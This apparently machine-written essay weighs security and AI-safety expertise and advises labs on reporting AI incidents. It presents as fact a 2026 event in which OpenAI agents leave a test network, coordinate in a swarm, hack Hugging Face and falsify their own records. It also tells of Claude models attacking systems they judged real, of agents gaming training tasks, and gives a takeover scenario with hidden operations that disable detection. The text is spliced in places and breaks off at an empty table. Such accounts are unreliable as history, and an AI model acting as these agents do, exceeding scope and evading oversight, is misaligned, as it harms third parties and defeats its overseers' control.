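Experts can be wrong even when they have nothing to sell. Three well-known accounts of expertise suggest that security professionals should be good at judging how an attack worked in an AI incident or which controls were missing, and worse at judging why a model acted as it did or how fast models will improve. The cases from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this prediction, but AI specialists also misjudged at first why the models acted as they did, and several kinds of forecasters have underestimated AI progress.

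### Regular cues and prompt feedback

Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist known for documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A commander who senses that a burning building is about to collapse meets both conditions, but a stock picker does not, because a share's price would already reflect any reliable public clue to its future.

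Most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors can be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. They may not notice the difference, because a wrong intuition feels the same as a right one. Klein found that engineers and weather forecasters usually decline to judge matters outside their competence. If so, press coverage of the AI incidents leaves out the most careful engineers, because reporters rarely write about people who decline to comment.

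In *Frequently Asked Questions on Expertise*, jtpeterson objects that this theory treats intuition as recognising familiar patterns, whereas experts also adapt to patterns they have never seen. Kahneman and Klein partly answer this by saying that a real expert notices when a case fits no familiar category. A more practical difficulty is that people can't apply the test until they know whether a field is regular, which Kahneman and Klein admit isn't always easy to tell. The psychologist Philip Tetlock took about 15 years to show that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. In July 2026, nobody had enough experience of large groups of cooperating agents to know how regular their behaviour was.

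The theory is also about intuition, so it applies more to a quick verdict given to a journalist than to a judgment reached after a week of reading logs.

### Judging outside one's field

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2019) examines experts who pass judgement in fields where they lack competence. His main example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for disease. Ballantyne defines expertise as having enough of a field's evidence and enough skill to interpret it. He calls questions that need evidence or skills from more than one field "hybridized". Whether OpenAI's agents went rogue is a good example, because the answer depends on both network logs and how training shapes a model's behaviour.

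Ballantyne considers three defences an expert might offer for judging questions in another field: that the other field has nothing relevant to add, that the expert's own evidence already settles the question, or that the expert's skills carry over. He thinks all three are rarely justified. Skills sometimes carry over. In one experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted their aim better when researchers moved an underwater target to a new depth. But people also use skills where they don't apply. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked the captain's age, about three quarters gave a number.

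Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* discusses who gets to decide where a field's boundaries are. This is a serious problem for the AI incidents, because the labs and security professionals can each accuse the other of trespassing. If the labs had ignored advice on sandboxing, as security professionals said, the labs were trespassing on security, while some security professionals were trespassing on the study of AI behaviour.

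In *Mind the guardrails*, Levy and Varley argue that trespassers, people who judge questions outside their own field, have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. They add that a justified trespasser must also know when to defer and to whom. Ballantyne suspects that most important questions require trespassing, and suggests never trespassing alone.

### Expertise without credentials

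The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, distinguish several kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field. People with interactional expertise know enough to discuss that work usefully with those who do it. Referred expertise comes from having contributed to a related field and helps people manage or assess work they could not do themselves.

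Collins and Evans's best-known example concerns sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear disaster contaminated the hills. The farmers had no scientific qualifications, but they knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater behaved there. In some respects they knew more than the government's scientists, who were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans argue that two sides can combine their knowledge as long as one learns the other's language, and that this side is then responsible for combining it properly.

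Open-source maintainers are in a similar position to the farmers. Daniel Stenberg can judge whether Mythos has found a real flaw in curl without knowing how Anthropic trained the model, but Anthropic needs to understand his objections if it wants to improve the model's severity ratings.

Collins and Evans also think that people at a distance from research become certain too soon, because they see only simplified accounts of it. Local experience can make people more sceptical. After years of dealing with the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant, the farmers had learned to question statements from it. Sean Heelan had a similar reason to doubt Anthropic's claims, because he had already found an apparent mistake in one of them.

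*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* warns that outsiders lack the expertise to judge which of two experts has the more damaging financial interest. That is a good reason to be careful about guessing how much to discount a lab's statements. The objection is weaker against Heelan, because he relied on a mistake he could check.

Critics of Collins and Evans have objected that people can identify the real experts only after a dispute is over. Collins and Evans reply that governments often have to make decisions before then. This explains why somebody must choose the experts early, but it doesn't show that Collins and Evans's categories will pick the right people. Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, criticised them for starting from "core-sets", the small groups of scientists directly involved in a controversy. In a dispute about an AI incident, the core-set would consist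 largely of lab employees, because they have the models and transcripts, but everyone else would want to check those employees' claims.

### The predictions and the record

The next table applies these ideas to six questions that security professionals answered, or could have answered, about the AI reports.

| Question | Feedback in ordinary security work | Record in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
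| How severe is a flaw? | Good on whether an exploit works, weaker on how much a flaw matters | Maintainers lowered many of Claude's ratings, but little evidence tests their own |
| How did the attack work? | Good, if logs survive | Good from those who used the evidence; Obsidian Security wrongly blamed a misconfiguration for OpenAI's escape |
| Which controls were missing? | Good, through audits and break-ins | Mostly right about isolation and monitoring |
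| Why did the model do it? | Almost none | Several denied any misalignment, which OpenAI and Anthropic later acknowledged |
| What did training contribute? | None | Few offered a view |
| How fast will models improve? | Slow, and soon out of date | Mixed |

This is only a rough check, because the outcomes were known before anyone drew up the predictions, but it shows that skill isn't enough without evidence. Obsidian Security was wrong about an attack path, even though analyzing attack paths is normal work for a security company and OpenAI had already said that its models used a zero-day.

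Thomas Ptacek is the clearest exception on the pace of progress. His forecast about the search for software flaws has largely held up. It was short-range and concerned a task he knew well, and he consulted other specialists first, as Ballantyne advises. Not all security professionals were slow to notice the trend, either. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) wrote that AI agents were improving at every phase of a cyberattack "faster than most of us expected".

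AI specialists have explained AI agents' motives less well than the theories might suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic both had the transcripts, yet their first explanations were at least partly wrong. Outside investigators corrected OpenAI's explanation by reading the agents' reasoning, and Anthropic corrected its own by experiment. This work provided feedback that nobody had gained from experience, so the specialists' main advantages were their methods and their access to the models, rather than better intuition.

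### Forecasts compared with outcomes

Experts can underestimate how soon AI will gain a capability in their own field. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. Most thought AI would not match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

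This mistake lowered their estimates of the danger. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if AI could match the virologists. By their own reasoning, many experts should have raised their estimates about fivefold once they learned of o3's result. Even with an excellent understanding of how diseases spread, they would still have underestimated the risk.

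In the other study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues found that people expected too much of AI. The non-profit Active Site had given 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, randomly assigning them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Parry's team asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

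| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. The virologists did worst, but the groups were small, and Parry and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions.

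The virologists' biggest mistake may have been to overestimate, more than fourfold, the novices' success without AI. This suggests that they had forgotten how hard their own work is for a beginner. In relative terms they expected less from AI than the superforecasters did, since their medians imply that it would improve the novices' success by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Security professionals could easily misjudge beginners in the same way. A penetration tester who calls an attack trivial may be right that any colleague could do it, but most people who might want to attack a company don't have a penetration tester's skills.

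The two studies suggest that AI's test scores can rise faster than experts expect, while AI helps novices less in practice than experts expect. Practitioners are therefore right to ask whether a high benchmark score will translate into real attacks. But the trial measured how much models from mid-2025 helped novices, so it provides little evidence about what an agent can do by itself in late 2026.

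Hacking has surprised forecasters more than some other abilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey forecasts with results at the end of the year. The median forecast for the top score on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The same forecasters overestimated how prominent a public issue AI would become in 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

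People who forecast well in general have still made errors about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions from a 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

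A person's profession seems to make little difference either. The institute now runs a regular survey of AI experts called LEAP. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported that individuals' forecasts varied a lot, but found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry or policy. It did not compare practising security professionals as a group, so it can't show whether their forecasts are better or worse.

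Expert forecasts about AI can become outdated quickly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, on the equations of fluid flow. This was consistent with the forecast but came about 14 years before its deadline.

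Forecasts of harm are harder to check. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked LEAP's experts about cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progressed slowly and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. The estimate of harm therefore depends heavily on the pace of progress, which experts have been poor at predicting.

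Even in a well-run survey, a single question can combine two separate ones. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argued that one LEAP question mixed up beliefs about AI progress with beliefs about how accurately a panel would judge that progress. The institute that runs the survey corrected its description of the question but said its main findings still stood.

### From test scores to estimates of harm

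One group of researchers tried to calculate cyber risk from benchmark scores by building nine models of different attacks. They split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Experts then estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the harm from each successful attack.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, 100 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is 100 × 10 × 0.05 × $200,000, or $10 million a year. If a better AI model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $32 million a year.

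This method multiplies four estimates, so security professionals can estimate what they know about, such as how often an attack gets past a familiar defence, and somebody else can estimate how many criminals will use the model. But the errors also multiply. If each estimate is 50% too high, the result is about five times the true value (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

The same researchers also used language models to simulate experts. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) compared the simulated answers with those of real security staff and found that the models' answers varied too little and clustered around the middle. One of the settings included only six human experts, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o. Still, a risk estimate based on such answers could make experts seem to agree when they don't.

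Human estimates can go out of date quickly. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* used a small 2025 survey of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, conducted before Anthropic had developed Mythos. The paper's historical argument has held up better. Individual hackers regularly launched large worm attacks between 1998 and 2005, until better security made this much harder. GovAI infers that many people would launch such attacks again if AI made them easy.

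Opinion surveys cannot establish whether people's worries about AI are justified. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reported urgent concern about catastrophic AI risks among 111 national security practitioners. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on those risks, supported the survey, and people who were already concerned may have been more willing to answer. The survey still shows that AI researchers are not the only people who worry about such risks.

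### Four errors

Experience with AI tools goes out of date much faster than experience with networks or programming languages. Stenberg said in May 2025 that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI help. That was true, but curl received one three months later. After that, even someone who knew curl well would have been wrong to repeat his statement. A practitioner's opinion is therefore hard to weigh without knowing which model they used and when.

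Technical experts can mistake a familiar attack for a harmless one. Kevin Beaumont dismissed the techniques in Anthropic's 2025 espionage report as off-the-shelf methods that defenders could already detect. But the damage also depends on how many times someone can repeat the attack. If a well-known technique works on 5% of targets, 20 attempts will produce about one victim and 1,000 attempts will produce about 50. People who investigate attacks are prone to this error because they are trained to look for the cause, and may feel they are done once they have found it.

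Technical expertise can mislead when engineers apply it to questions of motive. Obsidian Security said that a test environment was badly configured, then went on to say that there had been no alignment failure. Kahneman and Klein describe how people unknowingly answer an easier question in place of a hard one. Here, "How did the model get out?" replaced "What was the model trying to do once it was out?" An engineer can often answer the first question from the network settings, but the second requires access to the model's reasoning and preferably a way to rerun the incident under different conditions, as Anthropic did.

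**Choosing too narrow a comparison class.** A comparison class is the set of past cases someone uses to judge whether a new one is unusual. Snehal Antani compared the 2026 incidents with a prototype that left its test network in 2019. If the class is "programs that got out of a test", the Hugging Face hack is a fairly ordinary addition to an old category. If the class is "programs that found unknown flaws, shared them with hundreds of others and attacked a company nobody had told them to attack", it was apparently empty before 2026, but almost any event would look unprecedented if described that specifically. The choice of class should depend on what the listener needs to decide. Antani's comparison is useful to someone setting up a firewall, but not to someone deciding whether agents will respect a boundary when the firewall fails.

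### The same questions for AI safety specialists

AI safety specialists do not meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions when they predict catastrophes, because nobody has had repeated practice at forecasting AI takeovers with prompt feedback on the results. Specialists can know a lot about how today's models behave and still be guessing when they predict a catastrophe.

Working in the field doesn't necessarily make someone an expert, either. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an employee of an AI safety organisation describes their own judgement as "heavily vibes based" and blames their earlier scepticism partly on a lack of technical understanding. They had put the chance of disaster at between 5 and 15%, but after the Hugging Face hack they came to see a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responded. They say they changed their mind because of how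 vivid the incident was, though many colleagues had already thought the danger obvious. The vividness of an incident isn't evidence of risk, since a reader who found the hack boring would have the same facts.

Ajeya Cotra is a much better-qualified judge, and her account of investigating the hack is valuable because she lists what she got wrong. When she began work, a week before OpenAI's Black Hat talk, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately or that one agent had created some helpers. She did not expect a large group of separate agents working together. She had read that agents were leaving notes for one another, but thought this might be a garbled description of the summaries that agents write for themselves when they run out of working memory. Like almost everyone else, she also believed the answer-key explanation.

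She was also surprised that agents often helped the group when doing so did nothing for their own tasks, and that some went to great lengths to falsify their own records. The investigators found the falsification only on their second-to-last day.

Cotra's early mistakes resemble those of the security sceptics. She explained a strange report by something ordinary she already knew about, in her case how agents manage their memory. Her expertise led her to the wrong explanation, which she corrected once she had access to the messages. Her surprise is good evidence that the hack went beyond what a well-informed specialist expected from the public reports. It's weaker evidence about how far the hack went beyond what was already technically possible, since Epoch AI's Alexander Barry concluded that it had not required a jump in hacking ability. His conclusion is compatible with her surprise, because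 most of what surprised her was what the agents tried to do together.

Cotra's wider conclusion, that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, needs separate support. She compared the hack with publicly known cases from six months earlier, in which single agents altered a test or opened an answer file. She argued that another jump of the same size could lead agents to try very hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They might then disable the systems meant to detect the operation, recruit newer models and gradually take control of the company as staff handed more work to AI. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the company's AI.

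"Halfway" is hard to interpret without a scale, and two points are a weak basis for predicting a third. The scenario also has several steps. If there were five, and each had an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have about a 33% chance of happening (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That would still be alarming, and other routes could lead to the same result. But the figure depends heavily on the estimate for each step. At 50% per step, it would be about 3%.

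The steps also call for different kinds of expertise. Cotra has studied the agents' reasoning closely, so she is well placed to say whether they might try to keep a hidden operation going. Incident responders know more about whether an intruder could stay hidden in a company's network while people were looking for it. Judging how much armed forces depend on AI takes a third kind of expertise. In Ballantyne's terms, the question is hybridized. Cotra was careful to present her answer as a personal view.

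One part of her forecast is specific enough to test fairly soon. In late August 2026, she wrote that within six months, or by the end of February 2027, the most advanced agents would probably be able to establish a hidden operation inside an AI company. A lab could let agents attempt this on an isolated copy of its network while experienced incident responders tried to find them. Whether or not the responders succeeded, both kinds of expert would get some of the quick feedback they have lacked.

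## How should labs report dangerous behaviour to technical readers?

A lab should state what its model did, how confident it is in each part of its explanation, and what evidence would change its mind. It should assess capability, autonomy, propensity, containment and trend separately, because it can be sure about one and guessing about another. In July 2026, OpenAI had good evidence that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but its first explanation of why they did it was mostly wrong. If it had put 95% confidence on the break-in and 60% on the explanation, readers would have known which was more likely to need correcting.

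### Numbers and defined words

A lab is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it turns out to be right. If it assigns 80% confidence to each of 50 findings, about 40 should hold up under later investigation. Nobody can check this if the lab writes "likely" or "low" instead, because readers attach different numbers to those words.

Readers can misjudge terms such as "very likely" even when a report defines them. The UN's climate panel (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%. In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested such terms on members of the public in 24 countries. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, but they came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared next to the term.

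Labs' definitions are often looser than the IPCC's. In 2025, Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by two Claude models "very low but not negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), this meant that the models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. This definition explains one vague term with another. When Anthropic later raised a different risk estimate from "very low" to "low", outsiders couldn't tell whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold.

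METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, gave a much clearer estimate in November 2026. It had studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was probably about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the figures behind this:

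| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 times not surprising |
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same growth under other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth when other developers' models are included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the statistical error in one analysis. The third row shows that the choice of analysis matters at least as much, and a reader given only the interval would have missed this. METR also published the 1.4 figure, which fits its conclusion least well, and offered two explanations for it.

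Anthropic had been less careful about the same subject in August. It told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a factor above two was plausible. The public sentence may well have been true, but it ruled out a possibility that Anthropic had not ruled out privately, and a range would have been just as short.

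Readers can also tell when a numerical forecast is wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate was well above that range. If Greenblatt had predicted "modest acceleration", people could have disagreed about whether he was right.

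### What would change the estimate

A conclusion can be right even if the evidence offered for it is poor. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey about how people used the model. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field.

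Anthropic could have listed in advance what evidence would raise or lower its estimate. For example, it could have promised to reconsider if the model completed a certain research project without help. With such a list, critics can look for that evidence instead of arguing about the lab's sincerity, and the lab will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

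Researchers have studied the effect of false alarms mostly with weather warnings, and the results conflict. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, using a statistical model to adjust for other differences between the tornadoes and the places they hit. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29% higher and expected injuries 14 to 32% higher.

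Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and residents had little idea what the rate was. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, which matter more than survey answers, but places with many false alarms may differ from others in ways their model did not account for.

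In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that sometimes gave false alarms. Very high and very low false-alarm rates both led to worse decisions, while a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Participants made better decisions and were more willing to follow the advice when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

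Including a probability in a warning can help a security team decide whether to check its systems. Suppose a check takes 10 hours, and a break-in the team fails to catch takes 1,000 hours to deal with. Checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1%, so the team should act even on warnings that are wrong 95% of the time, provided it has enough staff to check them all. A team that receives more warnings than it can check has to choose between them, and it can't choose well if they all have the same alarming label.

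Unlike people sheltering from a tornado, technical readers can often check a warning themselves, and they remember who wasted their time. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, complained bitterly about worthless AI reports in 2025, but he changed his mind when the reports improved. This suggests that false alarms don't have to permanently ruin a source's reputation with experts, although one maintainer's experience is limited evidence.

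False alarms are also harder to identify for AI than for tornadoes, which either arrive within the hour or don't. If a lab warns of a 10% chance that a model will attack outside systems during a test, and the model doesn't, the warning may still have been correct. Readers could judge such warnings only by collecting many of them, so labs would need to state the probabilities as numbers.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

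A lab seems to lose little trust by giving a range. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some people saw a plain figure, while others saw it with a numerical range or a verbal warning that it might be wrong. Showing uncertainty made people trust the figures and their source slightly less, mostly because of the verbal warnings.

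*A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Public Science Communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that, in experiments, stating a margin of error usually had a positive effect or none, but telling people that scientists disagreed tended to have a negative one.

These experiments mostly tested the public, on subjects such as climate and unemployment. Engineers work with error ranges all the time, so they may be more suspicious than the public of a figure without one. They may also notice when a range is too wide to be useful. Both points are guesses, because no experiment described here tested security professionals reading a lab's incident report. A lab could easily test them by giving two groups of engineers different versions of a report and asking what each group believed.

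### "Escaped", "rogue" and "misconfigured"

On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, told the senators that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what people had actually observed. Painter is METR's president. Most of the common terms for these incidents mix observation with interpretation:

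| Term | What it suggests | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| "Escaped" | The model broke through a closed barrier | That someone left the way open, as in Anthropic's incidents |
| "Went rogue" | The model turned on its makers, or only exceeded its permission | The human decisions behind the test |
| "Accidental cyberattack" | The lab attacked someone without meaning to | That many agents knew the attack was out of scope |
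| "Incident response failure" | Staff handled the warnings badly | Why the agents attacked at all |
| "Misconfiguration" | A person set something up wrongly | What the model did once it was out |

Engineers tend to prefer wording that places responsibility on people. Willison (2026) described OpenAI as the attacker in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) focused on the staff who had missed the signs. Both descriptions are fair but incomplete.

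In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar objected to language that treats agents as people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had written that agents were "giddy with excitement" and "sacrificed themselves". Haldar agreed with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that this went too far, and wanted language closer to that of an air-crash report.

Crash reports are a good model, and they include what the pilot knew. OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a report that left this out to sound neutral would be less accurate. A lab can quote such reasoning without claiming that the agent felt anything.

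Calling an incident a "misconfiguration" leaves out how the model behaved. A Japanese summary on TechFeed blamed Anthropic's incidents mainly on faulty containment, but it also reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had carried on after concluding that it had probably reached a real system. Someone who heard only about the faulty containment would close the connection and think the problem was solved.

The industry's more formal phrases can have the same fault. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), written for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI labs, describes misaligned actions as ones "outside the intended scope" of an agent's deployment. That phrase is accurate and covers nearly every case, but the causes the paper gives are bad instructions, malicious inputs and accumulated errors. These don't obviously cover an agent that recognises a boundary and crosses it. The paper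 appeared in June, a month before the Hugging Face hack.

### Shlegeris's warning

Safety researchers can overclaim too. After the hack, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research noticed that many people he knew were calling it proof that current alignment techniques, such as training a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, don't work. Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI hadn't given some of the models this training, in which case the hack could not show that such training fails. He worried that people concerned about AI risk would overclaim and "look foolish when more evidence comes out".

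Scott Alexander, who quoted the warning in Astral Codex Ten, called it useful but pointed out that it rested on a guess. OpenAI had said only that the models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, and those filters are separate from the models' training. Shlegeris was also unsure whether alignment training would have prevented the attack, because released models often cheat too.

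The later reports partly support him. In its August technical report, OpenAI said the research model behind most of the attack was trained for persistence and for working with other agents, and acknowledged that research models often lack the safety training used for public releases. It promised to apply alignment training more widely, including to experimental models that only its own staff use. But OpenAI didn't say clearly whether this particular model had received any.

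OpenAI gave examples of how its training had rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way into the place where the original was stored and copied it. In another, an agent gave itself full control of a machine to change the time on a social media post. Willison had suspected earlier in August that training was central to the hack, because the first signs appeared while OpenAI was still training the model.

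The hack is poor evidence that alignment training fails, and better evidence that training can reward the wrong behaviour. Some agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, and one ran code on a Hugging Face server. This complicates the conclusion a little, but these agents were a small minority and had reduced safeguards. Anthropic's experiments with Claude Mythos 5 are a stronger reason to doubt that current training is enough, because the model kept attacking despite signs that its target was real.

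### What to publish, and when

Security researchers already have rules for releasing dangerous information in stages. Under the policy that Google's Project Zero adopted in 2021, a software maker normally has 90 days to fix a flaw. If it meets that deadline, Google waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days, with or without a fix.

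OpenAI roughly followed this practice after its agents exploited Artifactory. It reported the first flaw privately to JFrog on 6 July, JFrog told customers to upgrade on 27 July, and OpenAI described the agents' route on 26 August. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that JFrog fixed nine flaws and entered them in the public catalogue, where outsiders can look them up.

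A lab can say almost at once that an incident happened, which kind of system it affected, and what the lab's customers should do. It should send indicators of compromise to possible victims just as quickly. It can publish details of a flaw after fixing it. It may have to keep prompts that defeat a model's safeguards private for as long as they work, but it can still show them to an outside investigator.

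This system works less well for a model's behaviour, because a lab can't patch recklessness and then publish the details 30 days later. Without a natural deadline, a lab could withhold its evidence indefinitely. But an attacker learns little from a transcript in which an agent considers whether its target is real, so the lab usually has a weaker security reason to withhold it, and secrecy is harder to justify when it protects the lab's reputation rather than a victim.

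Harsh reactions can also discourage honest testing. Beth Barnes of METR argued, also in Astral Codex Ten, that OpenAI deserved some credit for testing models that rarely refused hacking tasks. It could have skipped those tests and reported that it had found no worrying ability. Similarly, a lab that looks for incidents and publishes them will seem more dangerous than one that never looks.

### Letting outsiders investigate

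METR wants labs to log all such incidents and open the worst ones to independent investigation. It had already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

An investigation would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were on, whether the agents deceived anyone and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause in the model's training, and ask whether the lab's planned fix would address it. Investigators would need to:

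- run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts and interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents
- ideally, retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. OpenAI's outside investigators in August did not get this much access.

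More access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing. For a study of Anthropic's progress, published 16 days later, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and saw far more, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

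Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because detailed advice on speeding up AI research could make the race between labs worse. Withholding this information also protects Anthropic's lead. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) handled the problem well by listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

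Technical readers still can't weigh the hidden evidence. METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. Outside experts would be most useful in this situation, because they might see an explanation that both groups had missed.

The missing evidence is relevant to a disagreement between METR and Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, praised Anthropic for allowing the study. He also supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which would let someone outside it read the full version.

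Auditors could do the same job. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The auditors will be most useful if they can read what a lab withholds from the public and say publicly whether it supports the lab's conclusions.

### Rewriting an alarming sentence

Suppose a lab announces: "Our most powerful AI went rogue, escaped its secure sandbox and hacked a hospital." The sentence might be defensible, but neither a security engineer nor a safety researcher could do much with it. An invented report of the same event might read:

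> On 3 March, during a hacking exercise, an agent running our unreleased model logged in to a server at a real clinic with a default password and read 40 appointment records. We had chosen its goal and tools, and it then worked for six hours without our input. We had left the test network connected to the internet, and nobody was monitoring the run. The prompt listed two permitted machines, and the clinic's server was not one of them. The agent wrote that the clinic might be real and carried on. We are about 80% confident that it understood the server was out of scope. We would lower that to below 50% if a clearer prompt stopped the behaviour. In 50 reruns against a copy of the server, the agent logged in 19 times (38%, with a 95% confidence interval of 26 to 52%). We have not tested other models, so we can't estimate a trend. The clinic has changed its password and has our indicators of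 compromise. We will publish a redacted log by 1 June.

| Original or missing | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
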